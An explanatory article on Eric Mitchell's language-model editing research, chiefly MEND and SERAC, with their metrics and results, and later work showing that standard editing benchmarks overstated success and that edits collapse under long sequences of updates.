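# Eric Mitchell's research on editing language models and what it means for alignment

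## The editing problem and how an edit is judged

Model editing means changing what a trained language model says about one thing, quickly and from very little data, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Models need such edits because training data contain mistakes and some facts change after training. Retraining a large model for every correction would cost far too much, so researchers look for ways to edit the existing model, which they call the base model.

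Eric Mitchell worked on this problem at Stanford University from 2021 to 2024, mainly with Charles Lin, Antoine Bosselut, Christopher Manning and Chelsea Finn. He came to it from robotics. His Knight-Hennessy Scholars profile, *Eric Mitchell*, lists a computer science degree from Princeton and a job at Samsung Research America working on the safe control of household robots. He completed his doctorate in June 2024 and went to OpenAI. His dblp bibliography, *Eric Mitchell*, lists the company's 2024 o1 System Card among his publications.

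His papers keep returning to one example. Theresa May stopped being prime minister of the UK in July 2019. In a Stanford lecture of March 2022, Mitchell (2022), in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, showed three well-known language models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-3, all still naming her, GPT-3 as late as November 2021. The correct answer was then Boris Johnson. (Johnson left office in September 2022, so anyone who had made the correction would soon have needed another.)

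### Why nobody can look up the wrong fact

A language model turns its input text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by large tables of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means setting these weights. One table can measure around 10,000 by 10,000, and the largest T5 model has 11 billion weights.

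The answer comes from the calculation as a whole, and none of these tables has a row that lists Theresa May as prime minister. The weights that produce the answer also help produce answers about football and geography. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, say that local corrections are hard because information is spread across the network in this way. Some researchers try to trace a fact to particular neurons or a single layer and overwrite it there. But they have to infer the location with a separate procedure, and as Mitchell told his students, either the tracing or the overwriting can fail.

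What a developer can always compute is a gradient. This starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability. Mitchell and his co-authors use

$$l_e(x_e, y_e, \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_e$ for the question and $y_e$ for its new answer. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Moving all the weights a small step against the gradient makes the new answer more probable. Fine-tuning is this step repeated. The gradient holds a great deal of information about how to get "Boris Johnson" out of the model, and none about which other answers depend on the same weights.

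### Three criteria and two scores

In this literature, an editor is any procedure that takes the base model and an edit descriptor and returns an edited model. The descriptor is usually a question with its new answer, but it can also be a plain description of the wanted change, such as "Be more positive about vaccines."

Mitchell and colleagues judge an edit by its reliability, generality and locality. An edit is reliable if the edited model gives the new answer to the question it previously got wrong, such as answering "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" It is general if the model also answers related inputs correctly, such as "Who is the UK PM?" It is local if the model behaves as before on unrelated inputs, such as a question about which team Lionel Messi plays for. They measure locality by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base and edited models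 on unrelated inputs, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

Edit success (ES) combines reliability and generality in one number:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathbb{E}_{(x', y') \sim N(x_e, y_e)\, \cup\, \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x') = y'\}.$$

Here $N(x_e, y_e)$ is the set of related questions with their correct answers, and $\theta_e$ are the weights after the edit. The term after the expectation is 1 if the edited model's most probable answer is correct and 0 otherwise. ES is therefore the model's accuracy on the corrected question and the questions related to it, and a perfect score is 1.

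Drawdown (DD) measures how much an edit damages the model's behavior outside what the edit should affect, and 0 means no damage. In the lecture, Mitchell worked through three questions, two that the edit should affect and one that it shouldn't.

| | Base model | Correct edit | Edit that misses the rephrasing | Edit that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson | Boris Johnson |
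| Who is the UK PM? | Theresa May | Boris Johnson | Theresa May | Boris Johnson |
| Who does Messi play for? | PSG | PSG | PSG | Boris Johnson |
| ES | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DD | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is why ES alone is worthless. A model that answers "Boris Johnson" to everything has perfect edit success.

Drawdown needs more care than the table suggests, because its definition changes between Mitchell's two main papers. In the 2021 paper, which introduced his weight-changing method MEND, drawdown is the loss of accuracy on other questions or, for models that continue a text, the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, the paper on SERAC, his method of storing corrections outside the model, instead count the share of answers that changed at all:

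$$\mathrm{DD} = \mathbb{E}_{x_{out}} \; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(x_{out}) \neq f_{base}(x_{out})\},$$

with $f_{base}$ and $f_e$ the models before and after the edit, and $x_{out}$ an input that the edit should not touch. For dialogue, where no single reply is correct, they switch again to a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can go well above 1. They warn in a footnote that their drawdown figures are not comparable with those of the MEND paper.

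The stricter count matters most when the base model is weak. One of the small T5 models in the MEND experiments answered only about 25% of its test questions correctly. After an edit naming Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. Its earlier answer to that question was also wrong, so its accuracy did not drop, and the damage shows up only in the second kind of drawdown. A very low accuracy drawdown on a question-answering model is therefore weaker evidence of locality than it looks.

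### Edit scope and hard inputs

The Mexican example also shows that a question about Messi is an easy test. Mitchell and colleagues define the edit scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. With several edits, the scope is the union of the individual scopes. A good edit changes the model's answers only for inputs in this set, which is hardest to achieve near the set's border.

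Hard in-scope inputs lie just inside the boundary of the edit's scope, and the edit affects them only by implication. Examples are "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". "Boris Johnson" is the wrong answer to both, so a model that has merely learned to repeat the new name will fail on them. Hard out-of-scope inputs lie just outside the boundary. They resemble the edit, but their answers should not change, as with "Who is the UK deputy PM?" or "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" Mitchell said in the lecture that edits failed in practice near this boundary.

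Mitchell and colleagues report several such failures of their own method, on a T5 model with 770 million weights. After an edit saying that Opel makes the Astra, the model still answered correctly about the Mustang and the Wrangler, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf too. When they corrected the artist of *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model's answer for *Back in Black* also changed, from AC/DC to Michael Jackson. An edit about who designed the Burj Khalifa did not spread far enough. The model gave the new answer when asked which firm was behind the design, but its old one for the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" They attribute the excessive spread to their training examples, in which the "unrelated" question is chosen at random and so is almost never closely related to the edit. Their test of generality was also easy, because the related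 questions were machine-made rephrasings. It did not check whether a model edited to name Johnson as prime minister would still call him a private citizen.

An edit's scope can also be unclear in a way that better test questions would not fix. Suppose someone edits a model to say that Johnson is the UK prime minister, then asks whether the UK prime minister went to Eton. Mitchell put this to his students as an open question. The model should answer yes if it believes that Johnson went to Eton, and no otherwise. The correct result of an edit therefore depends on the model's other beliefs, and if those contradict one another, it is unclear whether the edit has a well-defined scope. In both papers, the developer works around this by supplying examples of inputs whose outputs should change and inputs whose outputs should not, and the editor learns the scope from them.

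### Why fine-tuning on one example is not enough

The obvious way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the correction until it gives the new answer. This needs no special machinery and can be applied to any network, but it produces edits that are too narrow or too broad because the loss contains only one question and one answer. With billions of adjustable weights, there are countless ways to make that answer probable. Some change the answer for every phrasing of the question, but nothing in the loss favors these over changes that affect only one exact wording or make "Boris Johnson" more likely everywhere.

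How badly fine-tuning does depends on the task. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 100 steps per edit, stopping once the new answer was the most probable one. This worked well on BART-base, a small question-answering model, with an ES of 0.96 and almost no drawdown. On the 2.8-billion-weight T5-XL, ES was only 0.58 and the edits often failed on rephrased questions, though the larger T5-XXL reached 0.87. The worst result came from distilGPT-2, a small text generator that had to learn a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage. Its ES was 0.29, and its perplexity on other text rose by 0.938.

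One remedy is to limit how far the weights can move. De Cao and colleagues had found this inadequate, since a small change in the weights can still change behaviour a lot. Mitchell and his co-authors therefore penalised changes in behaviour directly, adding the Kullback–Leibler measure of locality to the loss. On distilGPT-2 the rise in perplexity fell from 0.938 to 0.059, but ES also fell, from 0.29 to 0.17. On GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, ES dropped from 0.80 to 0.36 while the damage barely shrank. The penalty also requires the developer to keep training data available for every edit. It can limit unwanted changes in behaviour, but it doesn't include rephrasings, so it cannot make an edit generalise to them.

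### Two earlier attempts to learn how to edit

An editor might learn how far a correction should reach from many past corrections, since one example cannot show this. Two groups had built editors on this idea before MEND. Each entry in the training dataset contains an edit, a related question with its correct answer, and an unrelated question. The training procedure makes the edit, tests the edited model on both questions, and adjusts the editor to improve the next edit. Researchers call this meta-learning because the learned editor is itself a way of learning.

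Sinitsin and colleagues applied it to the base model in Editable Neural Networks (2020). They train the model so that one or a few ordinary gradient steps will later make a good edit. In the notation of Mitchell and colleagues, the training loss is

$$L_{base}(\theta) + c_{edit}\, L_{edit}(\theta') + c_{loc}\, L_{loc}(\theta, \theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after a trial edit and the two constants $c$ set the balance. The first term keeps the model good at its normal task, the second rewards edits that take, and the third penalises side effects. At small scale this works very well, with an ES of 0.99 on both question answering and fact-checking. But the base model has to change before anyone has asked for a correction, so its answers may shift in advance. Training must hold a second copy of the original model to limit that shift, and the memory this takes ruled the method out for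 the largest models.

KnowledgeEditor, which De Cao, Aziz and Titov published in 2021, leaves the base model alone and trains a separate editor network. The network reads the question, the old answer and the new one, and produces a mask $m$, an offset $b$ and a scale $\alpha$ that reshape the fine-tuning gradient $\nabla$ for each table of weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(m \odot \nabla) + b.$$

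A full mask would be as large as the table it modifies, so to save memory the network outputs only a very compressed one, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Mitchell reported that edit success fell from 95% on a model with about 0.1 billion weights to 4% on one with 11 billion, and this compression may be the reason.

Both sets of figures come from the group that was proposing a replacement. The group ran KnowledgeEditor's released code with minor changes, and a fall to 4% is hard to attribute to tuning. It re-implemented Editable Neural Networks with one gradient step where the original used several, so those scores are less certain, though the memory use follows from the design. In 2021 the field still lacked an editor that left the base model untouched until an edit was needed, fitted on one graphics processor, and worked at 10 billion weights.

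### From MEND to the dissertation

Mitchell answered with MEND in October 2021. SERAC followed in June 2022, and ConCoRD, which makes a model's separate answers agree with one another, followed that November. CaMeLS, with Nathan Hu as first author, appeared in 2023 and deals with keeping a model current from new documents. Mitchell's best-known other work, Direct Preference Optimization, also appeared in 2023. C3PO, led by Moritz Stephan and colleagues in February 2024, returns to the problem of overgeneralising, this time for feedback that a user gives in words.

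In his dissertation, *From Pre-trained Language Models to Useful AI Systems*, Mitchell (2024) groups this work under three properties that pre-trained models lack: controllability, factuality and updateability. Learning from human preferences comes under controllability, and ConCoRD under factuality. MEND and SERAC share the chapter on updateability, which Mitchell includes because even a truthful model that follows its users' intent will go out of date. He thus treats editing as a way to keep a model current, and teaching a model how to behave as a separate task with its own methods. The division is not strict, since the editing chapter includes edits that reverse a chatbot's opinion on a topic.

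## MEND: changing the weights, and what happens as edits accumulate

MEND stands for Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition. It trains a small editor network to turn the gradient that fine-tuning would use into a better edit. The base model stays unchanged until someone requests a correction.

The obstacle is the size of the gradient. A $d \times d$ weight matrix has a gradient with $d^2$ entries, which is 100 million for $d = 10{,}000$. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a single linear layer that took this gradient as input and produced only the simplest kind of edit would need $2d^3$ weights, or two trillion, to edit one matrix.

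### From gradient to edit

The gradient of a layer has a structure that makes it far smaller than it looks. Call the layer's weights $W$ and the list of numbers it receives $u$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so that it gives the rate at which the loss would change if each output number moved slightly. For a single token (a word or part of a word), the gradient of the weights is exactly

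$$\nabla_W l_e = \delta\, u^\top,$$

a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i u_j$. The two lists have 10,000 numbers each, so 20,000 numbers contain everything in the 100 million. KnowledgeEditor also saved memory with a product of two lists, but it used one to approximate a mask. MEND's factorisation loses nothing.

An edit then takes four steps:

1. Run the question through the base model and keep the input $u$ of each layer that may change.
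2. Compute the loss on the new answer and work backwards to find $\delta$ for each of those layers.
3. Join $u$ and $\delta$ into one list, rescale its entries to comparable sizes, and pass it through the editor network, which returns a new pair, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
4. Subtract the product of the new pair from the weights: $\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a step size learned for each layer.

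A question has several tokens, so MEND does this for each one and adds up the products. It edits only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last three blocks of GPT models and the last two blocks of both the encoder and the decoder in T5.

The editor network has one hidden layer and adds its output to its input. Before training, it returns its input unchanged, so it starts close to ordinary fine-tuning and learns how to depart from it. With a random starting point instead, edit success (ES) on the small text generator distilGPT-2 fell from 0.86 to 0.27, and without the rescaling in step 3 it fell to 0.02.

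MEND learns from the same kind of examples as the earlier learned editors: a correction $(x_e, y_e)$, a related pair $(x'_e, y'_e)$ and a random unrelated input $x_{loc}$. Its loss after each trial edit is

$$L = 0.1 \cdot \bigl(-\log p_{\tilde W}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\bigr).$$

The first term is small if the edited model answers the rephrased question correctly, and the second is small if the model's output for the unrelated input has hardly changed. Training changes only the editor's own weights and takes less than a day on one GPU, even for a base model with more than 10 billion weights.

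### Why an edit reaches some questions and not others

The form of the edit determines what happens to every other input. If the edited layer receives some other list $v$, its output becomes

$$\tilde W v = W v - \alpha\,(\tilde u \cdot v)\,\tilde\delta.$$

The number $\tilde u \cdot v$ measures how far $v$ overlaps with the edited $\tilde u$. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In an example with invented numbers, $\tilde u = (1, 2, 0)$, $\tilde\delta = (-1, 0.5)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

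| Input $v$ | Overlap with $\tilde u$ | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 5 | (0.5, −0.25) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0.3, −0.15) |
| (2, −1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The edit shifts every output along the same line, in proportion to how much the input overlaps with $\tilde u$, so an input with no overlap gives the same output as before. The editor therefore has to find a $\tilde u$ that overlaps with the activations that "Who is the UK PM?" produces, but not with those that a question about Messi produces.

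Training MEND on random unrelated questions teaches it only the easy part of keeping an edit from changing other answers. The edit about Mexico's president presumably also changed the model's answer about the vice president because the two questions produce very similar lists of numbers inside the model.

### The 2021 results

MEND clearly beat fine-tuning on most of the large models of its day. On GPT-J, MEND's ES was 0.88 against 0.80 for fine-tuning, and perplexity on other text rose by 0.031 instead of 0.125. ES was 0.81 against 0.55 on GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion weights, and 0.88 against 0.58 on T5-XL. The two methods were closer on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. ES there was 0.89 for MEND and 0.87 for fine-tuning, and neither caused measurable drawdown.

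That last pair of results weakens the abstract's claim that MEND is the only approach that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion parameters. MEND beat fine-tuning by 0.02 on T5-XXL, the only model of that size in the experiments. The claim holds against the other learned editors, KnowledgeEditor and Editable Neural Networks, neither of which was usable on T5-XXL. MEND's main advantage over fine-tuning at this size was speed, since it makes an edit in one step and fine-tuning could take up to 100. MEND was not always best on small models either. On distilGPT-2, Editable Neural Networks had an ES of 0.93, compared with MEND's 0.86, and did less than half the damage.

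Mitchell and colleagues also tested MEND on batches of edits, where it computes each edit separately and adds the changes together. They used BART-base, which has only 139 million weights, and trained the editors for the batch sizes they tested.

| Edits at once | ES, MEND | ES, Editable Neural Networks | Drawdown, MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
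| 75 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

(The paper's text gives 96% for 25 edits, which does not match its table.) MEND degrades far more slowly than its rival, but a third of its corrections already fail at 125 edits. The overlap formula suggests that this happens because each corrected question receives its own push plus a small, unwanted one from each of the other 124 edits.

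### Learning from documents instead of corrections

MEND needs someone to notice an error and supply the right answer, but news arrives as running text, with nothing to mark which words matter. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on a stream of such documents hardly improved its answers to questions about them. They attribute this to the gradient from unpredictable words overwhelming the gradient from informative ones. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest …", a slightly outdated model already gives "Rishi" a fairly high probability, because Sunak was a well-known politician. It can hardly predict "Reports", since almost anything can begin a sentence. Much of the fine-tuning update therefore goes toward predicting a word that carries no news.

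Their method, CaMeLS (Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling), trains a small weighting model to set how much each token counts. In each round of training, the weighting model assigns weights to the tokens of a document, and a small stand-in for the base model takes one gradient step on the weighted text. The stand-in then answers a question about the document, and the training procedure adjusts the weighting model so that the answer would have been better. A penalty, again with a factor of 0.1, discourages changes to the model's behaviour on unrelated text.

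CaMeLS produced substantially better answers than plain fine-tuning on three streams of between 1,170 and 3,001 texts. It also beat simpler rules for picking out important words, such as favouring rare ones. Hu and colleagues trained the weighting model with distilGPT-2 as the stand-in, then used it unchanged on GPT-J, which is about 70 times larger. This suggests that a word's importance depends much more on the text than on the model being fine-tuned.

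Unlike MEND, CaMeLS is also trained for long runs of updates. Its training applies six updates in a row before testing the model with questions, and most rounds start from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. MEND's editor is trained only on the original base model, and each edit moves the model further from the one the editor was trained on.

### Locating the fact first

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues traced a fact to a place in the model and overwrote it there, an approach Mitchell had warned his students about. Their method, ROME (2022), treats a feed-forward layer as a memory, in which the input produced by a subject such as "Mexico" is the key and the layer's output for it is the value. ROME identifies a layer that matters for recalling the fact and adds the outer product of two vectors to its weights, so that the old key retrieves a new value. This has the same form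 as a MEND edit. ROME needs no trained editor, but it requires specifying which words in the question name the subject.

MEMIT (2023) extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it computes

$$\Delta = R\,K^\top (C_0 + K K^\top)^{-1},$$

where $K$ holds the keys of the new facts and $R$ the changes in output they require. $C_0$ records how strongly the model's ordinary inputs lie in each direction. As Gu, Huang and colleagues explain in *UltraEdit* (2025), it discourages changes in the directions where the model already stores a lot of knowledge. MEMIT thus limits unwanted overlap by calculation, where MEND tries to learn it from examples.

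Chenmien Tan, Ge Zhang and Jie Fu brought a similar calculation to MEND in 2024. Their method, MALMEN, keeps the editor network but solves a least-squares problem for the single change that best fits all the edits, rather than adding them up, because separate edits can cancel one another out. The least-squares step lets MALMEN make thousands of edits in one batch.

### How the usual tests inflated success

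By 2024 researchers were reporting near-perfect scores for many editors. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether the edits worked as well in an ordinary question-answering test. They assembled 19,249 questions from three standard collections, edited each model only on questions it had got wrong, and made every edit on a fresh copy of the model. On Llama-2-7B, the six methods they tested corrected 38.5% of the errors on average, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME corrected 58.5%, MEND corrected 33.3%, and a version of fine-tuning did best with 61.1%.

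MEND's result depends heavily on the model. On zsRE, the question set Mitchell and colleagues used, its reliability fell from 0.967 to 0.288 on Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.977 to 0.719 on Mistral-7B. The 0.719 was the highest score of the six.

The largest flaw that Yang and colleagues identified in the generation step is teacher forcing. A language model normally writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and has the model predict all the answer's tokens in one pass. If the model gets the first token wrong, it still predicts the second from the correct one. The method also fixes the length of the answer in advance.

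To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of this table keeps all the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Add a task instruction before the question | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| Drop teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 |
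| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Let the model write until it stops by itself | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

The biggest drop is in the final row. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another correctly answered "April 1st" but then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Users would be right to call both answers broken, but both models had learned the new fact, so the final row partly measures whether edited models stop after answering. The drop from removing teacher forcing is harder to excuse, because users can't supply the correct answer in advance.

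*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests a related worry. It joins the question and the new answer into a statement and has the edited model judge whether the statement is true, so that the correct reply no longer contains the words the edit promoted. The paper concludes that editing is too aggressive, changing outputs without regard to what the input means.

### Collapse under sequential edits

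A deployed model would receive corrections continually. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, MEND's reliability fell to zero on both models they could test it on, and so did its locality. The model had lost the corrections and could no longer answer unrelated questions either. ROME and MEMIT did no better than 0.002 on the realistic test. Fine-tuning kept 0.405 on average, but with severe damage elsewhere. (The paper gives an average of 9.3% for all methods other than fine-tuning. Its own table yields that figure only with fine-tuning included, and about 3% without it.)

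The failure starts within the first 100 edits. In a smaller run with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch was highly reliable at first, but its reliability fell quickly, and each new batch was less reliable than the last when first applied. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but that doesn't help if the errors are discovered over months.

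AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent the damage by projecting every change so that it has no overlap with the inputs that represent knowledge worth keeping. In the invented example above, this would put all of those inputs in the bottom row. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, AlphaEdit still scored 74% on Llama-3-8B after 20,000 zsRE edits, but it scored 0% on Mistral-7B.

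### Editors for millions of edits

UltraEdit, proposed by Gu and colleagues, uses MEND's two lists $u$ and $\delta$ but doesn't train an editor network. It rescales the lists, multiplies $\delta$ by a factor that depends on the size of $u$, and solves one least-squares problem for each batch of edits. The important step is the rescaling, which uses a running mean and spread of all the lists seen so far. UltraEdit updates these statistics with every batch because the numbers inside the model drift as its weights change. When Gu and colleagues froze the statistics, success after 20,000 edits fell from 84% to 1%. MEND computes its statistics only once, from the editor's training data, so stale statistics may account for part of its collapse.

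Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, examine why this rescaling works. They prove that if the drift dies down fast enough, the changes stay limited in size, and changes for unrelated edits interfere with each other less and less. Early edits then help later ones by making the running statistics more accurate. After 500,000 edits drawn from real Wikidata revisions, their refinement, StableEdit, scored 71% to 75% on three models, while UltraEdit scored 66% to 72%. MEND scored at or near zero in most of their tests after about 20,000 edits. It had also lost its speed advantage, taking 1.12 seconds per edit on Llama-3-8B compared with UltraEdit's 0.07.

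UltraEdit reaches a success rate of 81% to 83% after two million edits, but on a test with teacher forcing, where the unedited models already score 22% to 31%. Gu and colleagues also ran a stricter test on zsRE after 20,000 edits, with a language model as judge. This lowered UltraEdit's score from 90% to 53% on Llama-3-8B, below AlphaEdit's 58%, and from 85% to 24% on Mistral-7B. They did not repeat the stricter test at two million edits because of the cost. StableEdit's scores should probably be read with the same caution, since Ma and colleagues' figures for UltraEdit match the original paper's to the second decimal.

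Comparisons between these editors are shaky. RLEdit, a 2025 descendant of MEND, trains its editor network on whole sequences of edits. On one fact-checking test with GPT-J, it scores 14% in the UltraEdit paper and 97% in the one by Ma and colleagues. A gap that large must come from how the two groups ran their experiments, and it is bigger than most of the differences between methods.

Other researchers have largely accepted the criticism of the old tests. *EtCon* (2025) uses the realistic procedure to test its own method, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites its results as part of the standard picture of the field. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of UltraEdit's four authors, come closest to a reply in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They object to the use of a language model as the judge. The right answers in these datasets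 are usually under five tokens long, but the test lets a model write up to 512, so the judge may mostly be grading text that has little to do with the fact.

But they accept the point about teacher forcing. On 1,000 questions, dropping it lowered AlphaEdit's score from 96% to 78% and UltraEdit's from 90% to 59%. In their own test, which is even stricter, they give the edited model a multiple-choice question with its old answer, the new answer and an "uncertain" option. Models that wrote the new answer when asked directly often picked the old one from the list. One edited model correctly wrote "DC Universe", then chose its old answer, "New Gods".

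The newest editor, GLIME, was tested from the start without teacher forcing. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) combine the usual editing loss with three safeguards. They rehearse a few earlier edits at each step, keep new changes perpendicular to previous ones, and add a preference loss, related to Mitchell's work on Direct Preference Optimization, that rewards the model for still preferring good answers to bad ones on unrelated prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, with edits made one at a time, GLIME's reliability was 0.937 with teacher forcing and 0.830 without, while AlphaEdit's fell from 0.912 to 0.604 on the same questions. GLIME's edits carried over well to rephrased questions, at 0.800, but its score on unrelated questions was only 0.379, so even this editor has not solved the problem of locality over a long run of edits.

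## SERAC: storing corrections outside the model and deciding what they cover

The editing methods described so far all store corrections in weights that the model also uses for other answers. SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged, keeps each correction as text in a list, and checks every new question against that list.

Mitchell and colleagues stopped using gradients because they suspected that a gradient contains too little information about an edit's scope. Other researchers had suggested that a network may use separate sets of weights for different inputs. If so, the gradient for "Who is the UK PM?" may miss the weights used to answer "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", although the same correction applies to both questions. A gradient-based editor such as MEND is also tied to one base model, so a developer who switches models has to train it again.

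### How SERAC answers a question

SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model) adds three parts to the base model. An edit memory stores the edit descriptors. A small scope classifier estimates whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, and a small counterfactual model answers questions as if that edit were true.

Suppose the memory holds "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and "Who makes the Astra? Opel", and a user asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

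1. The classifier turns the question and each stored edit into lists of numbers and measures the squared distance $d^2$ between them. Its score is $e^{-d^2}$, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for distant ones.
2. SERAC picks the edit with the highest score. With invented distances of 0.2 for the Johnson edit and 3 for the Opel edit, the scores are 0.82 and 0.05.
3. Since 0.82 is above the threshold of 0.5, SERAC joins the Johnson edit and the question into one text and gives it to the counterfactual model, which should answer "the UK".
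4. If no edit had reached 0.5, the base model would have answered as usual.

With $g_\phi$ for the classifier, $h_\psi$ for the counterfactual model and $z^*$ for the highest-scoring edit, the rule is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{base}(x) & \text{if } g_\phi(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h_\psi(z^*, x) & \text{if } g_\phi(z^*, x) \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Mitchell and his co-authors train the two small models separately, on a dataset of edits with example questions inside and outside each edit's scope. The classifier learns to score in-scope questions close to 1 and out-of-scope questions close to 0. If $s_{in}$ and $s_{out}$ are the scores it gives to one question of each kind, training minimises the average of

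$$-\log s_{in} - \log(1 - s_{out}).$$

The counterfactual model learns to produce the right answer from an edit and an in-scope question. It never trains on out-of-scope questions, so it depends on the classifier to filter them out.

### The 2022 tests

In the main question-answering and fact-checking tests, each editor made ten edits at once. The plain question-answering test used questions from zsRE, with rephrasings in scope and random questions out of scope. The hard version added true-or-false and implied questions, as well as out-of-scope questions chosen for their similarity to the edit. For fact-checking, each edit was a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia revisions of early 2020, and the model had to judge claims using that evidence. The table gives edit success (ES), with drawdown in brackets.

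| | Plain questions | Hard questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.60 (0.00) |
| MEND | 0.82 (0.19) | 0.48 (0.26) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Lookup cache | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.52 (0.13) | 0.57 (0.01) |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.49 (0.03) | 0.28 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.01) |
| SERAC | 0.99 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.88 (0.05) |

The lookup cache needs no training. It stores the base model's internal representation of each corrected question and repeats the stored answer when a new question's representation is close enough. The cache beats MEND on plain questions, so that test probably measures little more than whether an editor recognises a rephrasing. The cache does much worse on the hard set, where the correct answer to an implied question differs from the stored one. On fact-checking, every method except SERAC scored close to chance, though SERAC also had the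 highest drawdown.

SERAC's results hardly changed with 75 plain edits, while MEND's drawdown at 75 edits exceeded its edit success. MEND did better with 75 edits in the earlier paper, but that was on a different model, with editors trained for that batch size. SERAC only adds entries to a list, so making edits one at a time gives exactly the same system as making them together. This was not guaranteed for any of the weight editors in the comparison.

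### Errors and costs

Most of SERAC's errors come from misjudging scope. In the hard question set, the counterfactual model answered 99% of the in-scope questions correctly, but the classifier recognised only 86% of them as in scope. On hard out-of-scope claims in the fact-checking test, the classifier's accuracy was 71%. In one example, the edit is about which American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the out-of-scope claim is about 1995 to 2017. A classifier that compresses each sentence into a single list of numbers can easily lose a difference that small.

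A slower classifier that processes the question and the edit together raised ES on the hard questions from 0.92 to 0.98, but it has to run once for every stored edit. If an out-of-scope question is mistakenly routed to the counterfactual model, the answer is likely to be wrong, because that model answered only 4% of hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

SERAC also needs a dataset of edits for training, and its memory grows with every correction. Each edit takes up only about 3 kilobytes, but adds another chance for an unrelated question to score above 0.5. SERAC also retrieves only one edit at a time, so it cannot combine two corrections in one answer.

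The small counterfactual model is probably the most serious limitation today. In the question-answering tests it made SERAC faster, taking 31 milliseconds to answer an in-scope question, compared with 87 for the base model alone. A small model is adequate when the answer is a name, but if the base model were a modern chatbot, a user who asked for an essay on the prime minister's economic policy would get it from a far weaker model. In return, the developer can reuse the editor, as the same SERAC editors worked almost equally well on T5 models of several sizes.

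### The notebook and ConCoRD

In a 2023 Stanford HAI interview, *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?*, Mitchell compared MEND to correcting a student's beliefs and SERAC to giving the student a notebook of corrections. He expected 10,000 updates to get mixed up less in a notebook than in the model's weights, though the published test had used at most 75.

Mitchell estimated that a large deployed model might need hundreds to thousands of updates a day, so the notebook of corrections would keep growing. He proposed periodically distilling it into the model. The developer would train a copy of the base model to imitate the whole system, notebook included, and then start an empty notebook. The SERAC paper lists this as future work and does not test it. Distillation would put the corrections into shared weights, so the developer would again have to check for side effects.

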